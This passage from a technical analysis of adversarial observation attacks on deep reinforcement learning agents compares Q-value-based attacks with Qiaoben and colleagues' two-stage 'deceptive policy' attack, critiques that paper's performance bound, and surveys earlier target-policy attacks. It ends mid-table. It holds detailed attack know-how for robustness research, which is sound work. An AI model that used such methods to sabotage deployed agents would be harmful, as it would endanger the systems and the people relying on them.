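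Pattanaik and colleagues argued that a trained agent's value function holds information about the worst sequence of actions. This is true in a sense, since the victim's Q-values include the −100 for Jump. But that value belongs to the left room, so an attacker that looks only at the current state's Q-values doesn't see it at the start.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues point out that "the worst action" is ambiguous, because an action's Q-value depends on the policy that follows it. They prove that both goals of the critic attack, MaxWorst (Lemma 26, Case I) and MinQ (Lemma 27), can miss the strongest attack when the attacker uses the victim's own Q-values. The environment is like the one for their Lemma 25, except that each option now leads to a room with two rewards. One room is better than the other without an attack but worse under attack.

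This example keeps the probabilities and the limit of 0.2 from the example for Lemma 25. The left room still offers +10 or −30, and the right room offers +1 or −1. Without an attack, the left room is still worth 2 and the right room is worth 0.6, so the victim's expected return is 1.72. Under attack, the left room is still worth −6 and the right room is worth 0.2. An attacker with either goal still ranks Left above Right because it uses the values without an attack, so it lowers the probability of Left to 0.6. The expected return is then 0.6 × (−6) + 0.4 × 0.2 = −3.52. If the attacker raised the probability of Left to 1 instead, the expected return would be −6. In general, the gap is twice the possible shift at the start times the difference between the two rooms' values under attack, here 2 × 0.2 × 6.2 = 2.48.

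The mistake arises only because the attack reverses which room is worth more. If the attacker could shift each probability by at most 0.02, the rooms would be worth 1.2 and 0.56 under attack. Left would still be better than Right, and both kinds of attack would be as strong as possible.

The attacker therefore needs a weaker condition than Q^(π_h) ≈ Q^π. Against a deterministic victim, it is enough that the reachable action with the lowest Q^π in every state is also the worst one under the strongest attack. In the two-room example at the small budget, the victim's value for Right is wrong by 13 (8 instead of −5), but the attacker still finds the worst reachable action.

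The order of two actions also can't reverse if the gap between their Q-values is larger than the largest reduction the strongest attack can cause in any state's value. Zhang and colleagues' theorem bounds this reduction, so one could in principle use it to check the condition, but the bound is too loose to help much here.

### One step of policy iteration

Standard theory supports a more favourable view of these attacks. Policy iteration finds an optimal policy in a decision process. It starts with any policy, computes its Q-values, and switches in every state to the action with the best Q-value. It then repeats these steps with the new policy. No round makes the policy worse, and with finitely many states and actions the method reaches an optimal policy after finitely many rounds.

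Zhang and colleagues showed that the attacker's task is itself a decision process, so the attacker can use the same method. The simplest starting point is an attacker that always shows the true observation. The attacked policy is then the victim policy π, and its Q-values are Q^π. The attacker improves on this by finding, in each state s, the permitted observation s̃ that minimises Σₐ π(a|s̃) Q^π(s, a). This is the MinQ attack, and π₁ denotes the resulting attacked policy.

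Nothing in this argument assumes that the attack will have little effect. The attacker uses Q^π because these are the correct values for an attacker that does nothing, which is where it starts. The attack also can't raise the return. The true observation is always among the permitted ones, so in every state

Σₐ π₁(a|s) Q^π(s, a) ≤ Σₐ π(a|s) Q^π(s, a) = V^π(s).

The left side is the expected return if the attacker interferes at this step only. If the attacker also interferes at the next step, the same inequality applies to whatever state the victim has reached, so two steps of attack do at least as much harm as one. Extending the attack one step at a time gives V^(π₁)(s) ≤ V^π(s) for every state.

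With exact Q-values, MinQ also lowers the value of at least one state whenever some attack within the budget can do so. If MinQ lowers no state's value, then V^π already satisfies Zhang and colleagues' formula for the lowest value an attacker can force, so no attack within the budget can harm the victim from any state. MAD and MaxWorst lack this guarantee, and MaxWorst can make the victim better off, as the example with three actions showed.

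Even one step can do a lot of damage in practice. Venkatesh and colleagues trained ordinary Q-learning agents to reach a goal on a continuous grid. Without an attack, their average score was about 4.1, and an untargeted PGD attack left it at 4.1. An attacker that used the agent's own Q-values to choose among 32 observations at each step lowered it to −20.8. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning lowered it to −18.1, which is about the same given how much the results varied between training runs.

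### Repeating the step

In the two-room example, one more round is enough to correct the mistake. At the large budget, the attacker's calculations are:

| Round | Value of Left at the start | Value of Right at the start | Attacker's choice at the start | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | Right | −5 |
| 2 | −100 | −5 | Left | −100 |

The one-step attacks went wrong because they stopped after the first round, which uses the victim's own values. The second round uses the values under the first round's attack, which already makes the victim jump in the left room and trip in the right one, so the attacker only has to change what it does at the start. A second round also corrects the attack in the example for Sun, Zheng and colleagues' lemmas. The rooms are now worth −6 and 0.2, so the attacker makes Left more likely and the expected return falls to −6.

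Some environments need more rounds, and the return may stay the same for a while before it falls again. Suppose that in the variant of the two-room example where the robot can jump only from the balcony, it can also play Spill in the left room itself, for a reward of 0. The attacker can cause any of these actions.

In the first round, the attacker picks Right at the start, Spill in the left room and Jump on the balcony, and the return is −5. In the second, stepping onto the balcony has a value of −100, so the attacker picks that instead of Spill in the left room. But Left at the start still has a value of 0, based on Spill in the previous round, while Right has a value of −5. The victim therefore goes Right again, and the return is still −5. Left doesn't have a value of −100 until the third round. An attacker that stopped as soon as the return stopped falling would have missed this. It can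 be sure it has finished only when a round changes no state's value, including states the victim doesn't currently visit.

This makes the method harder to use with learned Q-values. An attacker could run Robust Sarsa again with the first attack active, but in the two-room example the victim would then always go Right, so the record would contain nothing about the left room. To learn that Left now leads to −100, the attacker would have to let the victim go Left in some episodes and attack it there. The guarantee that no round makes the attack weaker also depends on having exact Q-values and finding the best observation in each state, and neither is realistic for a neural network.

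One can also recompute the values without running an attack at all. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) describes a way to do this while training a robust agent. The method first works out bounds on the agent's outputs over all permitted observations, to find which actions an attacker might be able to cause in the next state s′. It then trains a second critic towards the target

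r + γ × (lowest value of any of those actions in s′).

Robust Sarsa uses the action that the undisturbed victim took next, whereas this critic uses the worst action an attacker could make the victim take. In the two-room example at the large budget, the critic would learn −100 for Jump and then, because Jump is possible in the left room, also −100 for Left. At the small budget, with accurate bounds, Jump would not be among the possible actions, so Left would keep its value of 10.

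*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) uses a method that needs less computation, called Greedy Worst-Case Reward. It again considers one step at a time, estimating the worst case by taking the action with the lowest Q-value in each state instead of trying every sequence of actions. With the victim's own Q-values, it would give −5 in the two-room example at the large budget, so a developer can't treat the result as a lower limit on the victim's reward under attack.

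## The optimistic assumption and the two-stage attack

Qiaoben and colleagues replace the pessimistic assumption with its opposite. Their attacker expects the victim, once under attack, to do about as badly as the environment allows. If π⁻ is the worst policy, meaning the one with the lowest return of all policies, the assumption is

Q^(π_h)(s, a) ≈ Q^(π⁻)(s, a).

This is called the optimistic assumption because the attacker expects the attack to go well. An action's value is now the return the victim gets if everything after that action goes as badly as possible for the victim. In the two-room example, Left is worth −100 at the start and Right is worth −5, whereas the victim's own Q-values are 10 and 8.

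Qiaoben and colleagues say they prefer this assumption because victims under earlier targeted attacks performed more like the worst policy than like the unattacked victim. Their results only partly support this. The critic attack brought the agent's score in Pong close to the lowest possible, but Robust Sarsa reduced their Hopper agent's score only from 3,290 to 2,808.

A better argument is that the optimistic assumption becomes true when the attack works. If the attacker can make the victim copy π⁻ exactly, then π_h and π⁻ are the same policy and have the same Q-values. The pessimistic assumption becomes less accurate the more damage the attack does. But this argument depends on the victim being able to copy π⁻, which it often can't do when the attacker's budget is small.

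### From Q-values to a policy to imitate

An attacker could use the new values just as the MinQ attack uses the victim's, and look in each state for the observation that minimises

Σₐ π_h(a|s) Q^(π⁻)(s, a).

Qiaoben and colleagues minimise this sum in every state by setting π_h = π⁻. The sum is an average of Q-values, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. Since π⁻ is a policy that is worst in every state, it takes only actions with that lowest value; otherwise, switching to such an action would make it even worse. If the attacker can make the victim behave like π⁻, it no longer needs any Q-values.

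The attack has two stages:

1. Train a policy π⁻ in the environment with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO, but with the sign of every reward reversed. Qiaoben and colleagues call the result a deceptive policy.
2. In each state s that the victim reaches, find the permitted observation that minimises D_KL(π_h(·|s)‖π⁻(·|s)), and show it to the victim.

The first stage needs a new policy because the victim's network contains little information about how to fail. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which studies attackers that change a robot's actions instead of its observations. They argue that a trained policy encodes which actions suit its own goal, and that querying it does not reveal which ones suit the attacker's. Qiaoben and colleagues add that an attacker with expert knowledge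 of the task could write a deceptive policy by hand.

In the two-room example with the large budget, the first stage produces a policy that goes Left and jumps. The victim already goes Left at the start, so the attacker has almost nothing to change there. In the left room, the attacker alters the observation until the victim jumps, and the return is −100. Attacks that relied on the victim's Q-values sent the victim Right, where the return was only −5.

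If training finds the route, the attack also reaches −100 in the variant where the robot can jump only from the balcony. Repeated policy iteration needed three rounds in this variant, but the two-stage attacker plans the whole route in the first stage, when it controls the actions directly and can try stepping onto the balcony any number of times.

The shortcut can fail in states that π⁻ doesn't visit. Qiaoben and colleagues define a deceptive policy as one that minimises the return, which depends only on the states the policy reaches. A policy that goes Left and jumps has a return of −100 whatever it would do in the right room, so it could play Safe there and still satisfy the definition. If the attack then fails at the start and the victim ends up in the right room, the attacker would make the victim imitate Safe. Random exploration during training makes this less likely, because the policy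 sometimes enters the right room and can learn to trip there.

### Three approximations

The paper reaches its second stage through three approximations. The first replaces the original goal, the lowest return, with a distance between two policies. The attacker looks for the h that minimises

E over s ~ d^(π⁻) of D_TV(π_h(·|s)‖π⁻(·|s)).

Here D_TV is the total variation distance, and d^(π⁻) says how much each state counts in the average. It is the discounted frequency with which π⁻ visits the state:

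d^(π⁻)(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π⁻).

With γ = 0.99, the first state of an episode has a weight of 1% and the hundredth has one of about 0.37%.

This step discards all information about how much a mistake matters. In Pong, failing to copy π⁻ while the ball is far away adds as much to the distance as failing to copy it just before the ball arrives. The attacker also can no longer tell which of two imperfect imitations is more harmful. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's hallway has front stairs and back stairs, and a fall down either reduces the reward equally. If π⁻ has learned to use the front stairs, an attacker that can only cause a fall down the back stairs has no reason to prefer that fall to a trip to the kitchen. With the Q-values of π⁻, it would have chosen the back stairs.

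The average also uses the states that π⁻ visits, but the victim under attack may visit others. The two sets coincide only if the imitation is nearly perfect.

The second approximation replaces total variation distance with KL divergence. Qiaoben and colleagues explain that total variation distance has no exact formula for some distributions, such as mixtures of bell curves, so the attacker would have to estimate it by sampling or numerical integration. In Atari, the distance is easy to compute because it is a short sum over the joystick moves. For walking robots, KL divergence also still changes substantially when the two policies are far apart. Suppose both policies choose a force with a standard deviation of 0.1 and their average forces differ by 1. The total variation distance is above 0.999999 and the KL divergence is 50. If the attacker reduces the difference to 0.9, the KL divergence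 falls to 40.5, but the total variation distance is still above 0.99999, so its gradient gives almost no guidance.

In exchange, the attacker minimises an upper bound on the total variation distance instead of the distance itself. The bound is the square root of half the KL divergence, so when the KL divergence exceeds 2, the bound is above 1, which the distance can never exceed anyway. Reducing the KL divergence from 50 to 40.5 therefore guarantees nothing about the distance.

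The third approximation replaces the average over states with a separate problem in each one:

ĥ(s) = argmin over h of D_KL(π_h(·|s)‖π⁻(·|s)), for every s.

Qiaoben and colleagues justify this step by saying that the average is intractable because π_h determines which states come up. In their formula, however, the weights come from π⁻ and don't depend on the attacker's choices. If the attacker can choose its observation in each state independently, minimizing every term also minimizes the average, so this step involves no approximation.

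The loss came from an earlier step, which replaced the states visited by the attacked policy with those visited by π⁻. If the attacker had used the attacked policy's own states, it could have accepted a poor imitation of π⁻ in one state to steer the victim to states where it is easier to control. Solving a separate problem for each state rules out this trade-off.

Small errors can also add up. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026), a study of attacks on robot controllers, calls matching a target policy the standard template for targeted attacks, but warns that even with a good target policy, the attacker may not find perturbations that reliably cause the wanted behaviour over a long sequence of actions. The robot drifts away from the target's path, and the two then behave differently. One alternative is to train the attacker as well. In *RAT* (2024), a trained adversary generates the perturbations,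 guided by an "intention policy" that represents the behaviour the attacker wants.

### Computing the perturbation

Once π⁻ is fixed, the second stage is an ordinary targeted attack. Qiaoben and colleagues use FGSM or ten steps of PGD. For budgets in the ℓ2 norm, their PGD update is

sₖ₊₁ = sₖ − ε′ √|s| · gₖ / ‖gₖ‖₂, where gₖ = ∇ D_KL(π(·|sₖ)‖π⁻(·|s)).

The search starts from the true observation, s₀ = s, and moves against the gradient gₖ to lower the KL divergence. Dividing by the gradient's length gives every step the same size. Here |s| is the number of values in the observation, so √|s| is 84 for a single image of 84 × 84 pixels, and a step with ε′ = 0.001 is as long as a change of 0.001 in every pixel. If a step exceeds the budget, the projection brings the observation back within it.

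The victim's policy receives the altered observation sₖ, while the deceptive policy π⁻ receives the true state s. The target probabilities therefore stay the same throughout the search, and the attacker needs gradients only from the victim's network. This also avoids the mistake that Zhang and colleagues found in the original critic attack. If π⁻ received the altered observation too, the search might find an image for which the two policies agree, even though π⁻ would act differently in the true state.

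Qiaoben and colleagues say that they add the entropy of the attacked policy to the KL divergence to make the attacked policy smoother. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability: H(π_h) = −Σₐ π_h(a|s) ln π_h(a|s). It is zero for a policy that always takes the same action. The KL divergence already contains it, with a minus sign:

D_KL(π_h‖π⁻) = −H(π_h) − Σₐ π_h(a|s) ln π⁻(a|s).

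Adding the entropy with a weight of 1 cancels the first term. The attacker then minimises only the second term, which is lowest when the victim puts all the probability on the most likely action under π⁻. If π⁻ chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, minimising the KL divergence alone pushes the victim towards the same probabilities. Adding the entropy pushes it towards 1 and 0, which is less smooth, while subtracting the entropy pushes it towards 0.75 and 0.25.

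The stated purpose therefore fits a minus sign better than a plus sign. A plus sign could still make the attack stronger, because some of the randomness in π⁻ may be left over from exploration and do no extra harm. For a walking robot whose policy adds noise of a fixed size to its forces, the entropy term makes no difference, because the entropy is the same for every observation.

### Actions that the deceptive policy almost never takes

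D_KL(π_h‖π⁻) weights each action's log-ratio, log(π_h(a|s)/π⁻(a|s)), by the victim's probability of taking that action. If the victim gives some probability to an action that π⁻ almost never takes, the ratio inside the logarithm is very large.

Suppose π⁻ takes the stairs with probability 0.999 and goes to the kitchen with probability 0.001, while the victim under attack, π_h, chooses each with probability 0.5. The KL divergence D_KL(π_h‖π⁻) is then about 2.8. If π⁻ went to the kitchen only once in a million times, its behaviour would be practically the same, but the divergence would rise to 6.2. In the opposite order, D_KL(π⁻‖π_h) is about 0.69 in both cases.

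The attacker therefore concentrates on removing actions that π⁻ avoids, and may accept a less harmful result to do so. Suppose π⁻ takes the stairs with probability 0.9, stands still with probability 0.0999 and goes to the kitchen with probability 0.0001, and the attacker can produce one of two behaviours:

| Behaviour | Stairs | Stand still | Kitchen | Total variation distance from π⁻ | D_KL(π_h‖π⁻) |
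|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The KL divergence favours B, because A includes some trips to the kitchen. But if the return is −18 for the stairs, 0 for standing still and 10 for the kitchen, A has the lower expected return, at −15.7 compared with −12.6 for B. Total variation distance would have favoured A.

With D_KL(π_h‖π⁻), the deceptive policy π⁻ cannot be fully deterministic. The victim's network normally gives every action at least a tiny probability, so the divergence would be infinite for every observation, with no gradient to follow. A deterministic target does work in the opposite order. If π⁻ always takes action a*, D_KL(π⁻‖π_h) equals −ln π_h(a*|s), the loss that Pattanaik and colleagues minimised for the action with the lowest Q-value.

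### How the objective differs from MAD's

MAD maximises D_KL(π(·|s)‖π_h(·|s)), the KL divergence from the victim's normal behaviour. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses MAD as a baseline. The paper describes MAD as "reward- and cost-agnostic" and notes that it can strongly disturb a victim without aiming at any particular harm. The two-stage attack instead minimises the distance to π⁻, and the rewards affect it through the training of π⁻.

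The two attacks can push a victim in opposite directions. For example, a robot with one joint might have a policy that normally applies an average force of 0.2, and an attacker might be able to move this average anywhere between −0.4 and 0.6. MAD moves it to −0.4, the value furthest from 0.2. If π⁻ applies an average force of 0.5, the two-stage attack moves the victim's average to 0.5.

With several joints, those with less random variation count for more, as in MAD. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, this weighting depends on the variation of the second policy in the KL divergence. In the two-stage attack, that policy is π⁻, so the attacker tries hardest to match π⁻'s actions on the joints where they vary least.

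The two-stage attack also avoids MAD's mistake with the partly random vacuum cleaner. The attacker could change the probability of the kitchen to 0.2 or 0.99, and MAD chose 0.99. If π⁻ takes the stairs with probability 0.99, the KL divergence between the attacked policy and π⁻ is 0.43 when the kitchen's probability is 0.2 and 4.50 when it is 0.99, so the two-stage attacker chooses 0.2.

Unlike MAD, the two-stage attack usually needs no added noise to start its search. The victim and π⁻ behave differently in most states, so the gradient is nonzero from the start.

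### What the attack costs

The first stage takes little compute, according to the paper. Qiaoben and colleagues trained each deceptive policy in Atari for 1 million steps. The victim policies took 10 million steps with DQN or PPO and 40 million with A2C, so a deceptive policy needed between a tenth and a fortieth as many. In each setting they trained five deceptive policies, for a total of 5 million steps, and used the one with the median reward.

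For MuJoCo they report only 1,000 steps per deceptive policy. They took the victims from earlier work and don't say how long those were trained, but Zhang and colleagues trained comparable PPO agents for 2 million steps on Walker2d and Hopper. A full-length episode in these environments normally lasts 1,000 steps, so if the reported 1,000 are simulator steps, π⁻ had about one full episode's worth of experience. That would be very little for learning to walk backwards, so they may be network updates instead.

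The second stage adds a search for a perturbation at every observation. Qiaoben and colleagues report that generating the perturbations with FGSM took less than a minute in each Atari game. With PGD, it took less than two minutes in Pong, Qbert and SpaceInvaders, and less than ten in BeamRider. In MuJoCo, generating them for an episode took less than a minute.

Training π⁻ doesn't involve the victim, so a developer could use one deceptive policy to test many agents in the same environment. Qiaoben and colleagues trained deceptive policies with A2C for both their DQN and their A2C victims. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning against one victim would normally need new training for the next. Lee and colleagues trained theirs for 5 million steps, as many as the victim. But a deceptive policy trained without the victim can't take into account what an attacker can make that victim do.

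### Earlier attacks that make a victim follow another policy

Qiaoben and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, their method is the first to follow the optimistic assumption. At least four earlier papers describe attacks that make an agent follow another policy, and in two of them the attacker trained that policy to minimise reward.

The earliest two-stage attack appeared in January 2017, in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017). The attacker first trained a DQN, the target policy, on a reward of its choosing. In the main experiment, on Pong, this reward was the opposite of the game score, so the target policy learned to lose. At every step, the attacker looked up the action the target policy would take in the next state and altered the image to make the victim favour that action. The attacker didn't know the victim's weights,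 so it computed the changes on a replica network. The victim's reward soon fell below that of an unattacked agent, and the victim kept losing for the rest of the experiment.

This attack has the same first stage as the one by Qiaoben and colleagues, but its victim is still learning. The altered images become part of the victim's training data, and the attacker aims to make it learn a bad policy. Such an experiment can't measure how badly a fully trained agent might perform, because the attack changes the agent.

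Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, attacked agents that were already trained. They tried to make a Pong agent hit the ball to the middle fifth of the opponent's line as often as possible, whether or not this won points. Their main method, which has no target policy, places a second network in front of the victim to generate the perturbations and trains the pair as a single DQN with the victim's weights fixed.

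For comparison, Tretschk and colleagues adapted Behzadan and Munir's attack to fixed victims. They trained a DQN for the new goal and used FGSM to push the victim towards the DQN's actions. This baseline has both stages of the later attack, except that the target policy doesn't minimise the victim's reward. It worked about as well as the main method on five agents they had trained, where FGSM caused the intended action 86–95% of the time. The same target policies were much less useful against three agents released by OpenAI, because these were harder to control. FGSM caused the intended action only 49–61% of the time, and the baseline did much worse than the main method.

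In *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations* (2019), Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin used a target policy to help the victim. They attacked a DQN agent in Space Invaders so that it would imitate Rainbow, a stronger agent, and the DQN agent's score rose almost to Rainbow's level. They minimised a KL divergence with its arguments in the opposite order to that of Qiaoben and colleagues, using Rainbow's preferred action as a deterministic target in the first argument. The best scores came when more than 95% of the victim's actions matched Rainbow's. A single gradient step could stop the agent from taking its preferred action, but it wasn't precise enough to make the agent take a particular other one.

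With a somewhat larger budget, they also made an untrained DQN take Rainbow's action more than 90% of the time and score as well as a DQN trained for 200 million steps. The behaviour came almost entirely from the perturbations, which shows how much control an attacker can have over some networks. In *CopyCAT* (2020), the same researchers computed such perturbations in advance so that an attacker could apply them in real time.

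The closest precedent is the attack in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020), which altered the observations of one agent in a trained team of five playing the strategy game StarCraft II. The attacker first trained a DQN to choose actions for the victim that would minimize the team's total reward, treating the victim's teammates as part of the environment. It then altered the victim's observations to make the victim take those actions. The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%, and its average reward from 20 to 9.4.

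When the attacker controlled the victim's actions directly, always choosing the action with the lowest of the victim's own Q-values left the team with a reward of 10.52, while the trained target policy left it with 9.39. Under the lowest-Q-value method, the victim walked away from the battle and survived in hiding. Under the target policy, it hid until its team was almost defeated and then approached the enemy to be defeated too. The victim's Q-values did not indicate this two-part plan.

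Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues went further than Qiaoben and colleagues by discouraging target actions that were hard to cause. They noticed that an action was especially hard to cause when the victim valued it much less than its preferred action. In a second version, they therefore added a penalty to the training of the target policy, equal to λ times the square of this difference in value. With this penalty, altering the observations lowered the team's reward by 10.62, almost as much as the 10.65 from controlling the victim directly. With the smallest perturbation steps, though, the action with the lowest Q-value was still a far better target than either trained policy.

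| Attack | Victim during the attack | What the target policy was trained to do |
|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Munir | still learning | lose at Pong |
| Tretschk and colleagues, baseline | fixed | hit the middle of the opponent's line |
| Hussenot and colleagues | fixed | score highly |
| Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues | fixed | minimise the team's reward |
| Qiaoben and colleagues | fixed | minimise the victim's return |

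Qiaoben and colleagues cite the StarCraft paper but list it among the attacks that follow the pessimistic assumption, saying that it pushes the victim towards its least preferred action. That describes one of the paper's simpler methods, but not its main attack. Training a policy to minimise reward and making an already trained agent imitate it was therefore not new in 2021, but Qiaoben and colleagues stated the assumption behind the method explicitly and derived a performance bound for it. They also matched the target's full action probabilities, whereas the four earlier attacks aimed at one action at a time. This let them apply the method to walking robots with continuous forces.

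## What the theory guarantees, and what happens when the deceptive policy is out of reach

Qiaoben and colleagues prove that a victim that copies a deceptive policy closely enough must do almost as badly as the environment allows. They express this as an upper limit on the victim's return under attack:

R(π_h) ≤ R(π⁻) + α̂ + Cβ₁/(1 − γ) + 2γC√(β₀/2)/(1 − γ)².

The limit is an upper bound on the victim's return, so it is a guarantee for the attacker, who wants that return to be low. It doesn't give a developer a guaranteed minimum.

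### What the terms mean

Here, R(π⁻) is the lowest return any policy can get in the environment. The remaining terms account for the ways the attack can fail to reach that minimum.

- α̂ is the gap between the environment minimum and the return of the best deceptive policy the attacker has. If the worst possible return is −21 and training produces a policy with a return of −19, α̂ is 2.
- β₁ is the largest relative difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same action, max |π_h(a|s)/π⁻(a|s) − 1|, over all states and actions. If π⁻ takes some action 1% of the time and the attacked victim takes it 3% of the time, β₁ is at least 2.
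- β₀ is the largest KL divergence D_KL(π_h‖π⁻) in any state.
- C measures how much one step of the victim's behaviour can matter. It is based on the advantages of the victim's actions relative to π⁻, written A^(π⁻)(s, a).

In β₁, β₀ and C, π⁻ is the policy the attacker trained, which may not be a worst policy. Qiaoben and colleagues set α̂ to zero for any attacker that can train with reversed rewards. This assumes that the training finds a worst policy, which no algorithm guarantees in a large environment.

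### Where the bound comes from

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted to update a robot's policy without breaking safety limits during training, so they needed to know how far apart the returns of two policies can be. They start from a known formula. Applied to the attack, it is

R(π_h) − R(π⁻) = 1/(1 − γ) × E over s ~ d^(π_h), a ~ π_h of A^(π⁻)(s, a).

The difference between the attacked victim's return and that of π⁻ is exactly the discounted sum of the advantages of the victim's actions, where an action's advantage is how much better it is than following π⁻ from the same state. In the two-room example, which has no discounting, π⁻ goes Left and jumps, for a return of −100. If the victim goes Left and plays Safe, for a return of 10, its first action has an advantage of 0 and its second has an advantage of 10 − (−100) = 110. The advantages add up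 to 110, which is the difference between the two returns.

The formula uses the states that π_h visits. Achiam and colleagues wanted to judge a new policy before running it, when they only had states visited by the old one. They therefore average over the old policy's states and add a penalty for the substitution. With π⁻ as the old policy, this gives

R(π_h) − R(π⁻) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × E over s ~ d^(π⁻), a ~ π_h of A^(π⁻)(s, a) + 2γCβ/(1 − γ)²,

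where β is the average total variation distance between the policies in the states that π⁻ visits. The penalty is large because one different action can send the two policies to different states, and they may never meet again. The chance of a different action at a given step is about the total variation distance, and the consequences can last for the rest of the episode. Each of these effects adds up over time and contributes a factor of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the two factors together multiply the distance by 10,000.

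Qiaoben and colleagues then replace the first term with Cβ₁/(1 − γ), replace β with its upper limit √(β₀/2), and add α̂.

Their first replacement contains a mistake. They define C as the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average advantage of the victim's actions. In the proof, they take the factor β₁ out of an average and are left with the average advantage of π⁻'s own actions. That average is always zero, because advantages are measured relative to π⁻, so the step would prove that the first term can never be positive. The argument works if C is instead the largest absolute advantage of any single action, max |A^(π⁻)(s, a)|. This change cannot make C smaller, and the rest of the proof still holds. C has this corrected meaning from here on.

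### How close the imitation must be

Qiaoben and colleagues use the bound to compare their attack with a rival attack e, whose return is α_e above the environment minimum. Their attack is certain to do more harm if its upper limit is below the rival's return. They also show that β₀ is never larger than β₁, so the condition needs only β₁:

Cβ₁/(1 − γ) + 2γC√(β₁/2)/(1 − γ)² < α_e − α̂.

This is a quadratic inequality in √β₁, and its solution is

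√β₁ < [−√2·γC + √(2γ²C² + 4C(α_e − α̂)(1 − γ)³)] / [2(1 − γ)C].

The paper gives the right side as a bound on β₁ instead of √β₁, and omits the C in front of (α_e − α̂). Both errors remain in Qiaoben and colleagues' February 2023 revision of the preprint.

Suppose γ = 0.99, C = 1, α̂ = 0 and the rival's return is 10 above the environment minimum. The right side is then about 0.0007. The missing C makes no difference here, but the missing square root means β₁ has to be below 0.0007², or about 0.0000005. If π⁻ takes an action half the time, the attacked victim would have to take it between 49.99997% and 50.00003% of the time.

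The condition doesn't need to be this strict. β₁ is the largest relative difference in any state, so it also covers the states that the attacked victim visits. One can therefore apply it to the exact formula directly, without switching to the states of π⁻ and paying the penalty:

R(π_h) ≤ R(π⁻) + α̂ + Cβ₁/(1 − γ).

The attack now beats the rival if β₁ is below (α_e − α̂)(1 − γ)/C, which is 0.1 in the example.

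| How one obtains the condition | β₁ must be below |
|---|---|
| Formula as printed | 0.0007 |
| Same inequality, solved correctly | 0.0000005 |
| Exact formula | 0.1 |

The printed theorem's conclusion is therefore true in this example, although its proof doesn't establish it. The two bounds also differ greatly when the imitation is good. At β₁ = 0.01, the paper's inequality limits the victim's return to about 1,401 above the minimum, while the exact formula limits it to 1 above. With these values of γ and C, no policy's return can be more than 100 above that of π⁻, so the paper's bound doesn't rule out any policy.

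Even a limit of 0.1 is hard to meet when π⁻ rarely takes some action. If π⁻ takes it once in a thousand steps, the victim must take it between 0.9 and 1.1 times in a thousand. For walking robots, the condition is impossible to meet unless the imitation is perfect. Their policies usually draw forces from normal distributions, and if two of these differ at all, the ratio of their densities goes to zero or infinity far from the centre. This makes β₁ at least 1, while the exact formula never allows a threshold above 1. The theorem therefore does not apply to the MuJoCo experiments.

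Total variation distance gives a more useful condition. By the exact formula, the attacked victim's return exceeds that of π⁻ by at most 2C/(1 − γ) times the average distance, averaged over the states the victim visits under attack. In the example, an average distance below 0.05 is enough to beat the rival. The condition also applies to Gaussian policies.

If π⁻ is exactly a worst policy, β₁ isn't informative. In the states it visits, π⁻ then takes only the most harmful actions. If the victim takes any other action in those states, β₁ involves a division by zero and is infinite. If the victim also takes only the most harmful actions there, its return already equals the environment minimum. The bound can be informative only when π⁻ is slightly better than the worst policy and sometimes takes a less harmful action.

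The theorem also doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the observations, so it applies equally to an untargeted attack that happens to make the victim behave like π⁻. Checking the theorem's condition requires knowing how the victim behaves under attack in every state, whereas a few episodes are enough to estimate the victim's return directly. The theorem is therefore more useful as an explanation of why good imitation works than as a test an attacker could use in advance.

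### When the budget is too small

The bound limits how far the attacked victim's return can be above the environment minimum, which may be far below anything the attacker can reach. The attacked victim's return is never below the reachable minimum, so the allowances in the bound must add up to at least the gap between the two minimums. If a rival attack already achieves the reachable minimum, the condition for beating it can never hold. Qiaoben and colleagues restrict their claim to "an appropriate noise level", which in practice means a budget large enough to make the victim copy π⁻ almost perfectly.

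In the two-room example with the small budget, the attacker lets the victim go Left, as π⁻ would, but then can't make it jump. The victim plays Safe and collects +10, the same as it would without an attack.

An attacker that uses the victim's own Q-values gets −5, the true worst case. The pessimistic assumption gives Left a value of 10, which is exact at this budget because the attacker has no influence in the left room. The optimistic assumption gives Left a value of −100, which is too low by 110.

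At some budgets between the two, the victim may jump only part of the time. Suppose the attacker can make it jump with probability p in the left room and still make it trip every time in the right one. Going Left then has an expected return of 10 − 110p.

| Highest probability of Jump | Two-stage attack | Attack with the victim's Q-values | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | −5 | −5 |
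| 0.1 | −1 | −5 | −5 |
| 0.2 | −12 | −5 | −12 |
| 0.5 | −45 | −5 | −45 |
| 1 | −100 | −5 | −100 |

The two-stage attack is stronger when p exceeds 15/110, or about 14%, so the victim doesn't have to copy π⁻ well for the attack to be the right choice. At p = 0.2, the true value of Left under attack is −12. The pessimistic estimate of 10 is off by 22 and the optimistic estimate of −100 is off by 88. The optimistic attacker still makes the better decision, because it correctly ranks Left as more harmful than Right and the choice depends only on that ranking.

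With other rewards, the break-even point could be much higher. If Jump lost the victim only 10 points instead of 100, going Left would give an expected reward of 10 − 20p, and the attacker would need to make the victim jump more than 75% of the time. Optimism works best when the worst outcome is much worse than all the others, because even a small chance of it then outweighs a smaller but certain loss.

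### Imitations that are close but do little harm

A different problem can arise even if there is only one decision to make. Suppose that three actions have rewards of +10, −8 and −10, and that π⁻ takes them with probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. The budget allows the attacker to produce one of two behaviours:

| Behaviour | +10 | −8 | −10 | D_KL(π_h‖π⁻) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
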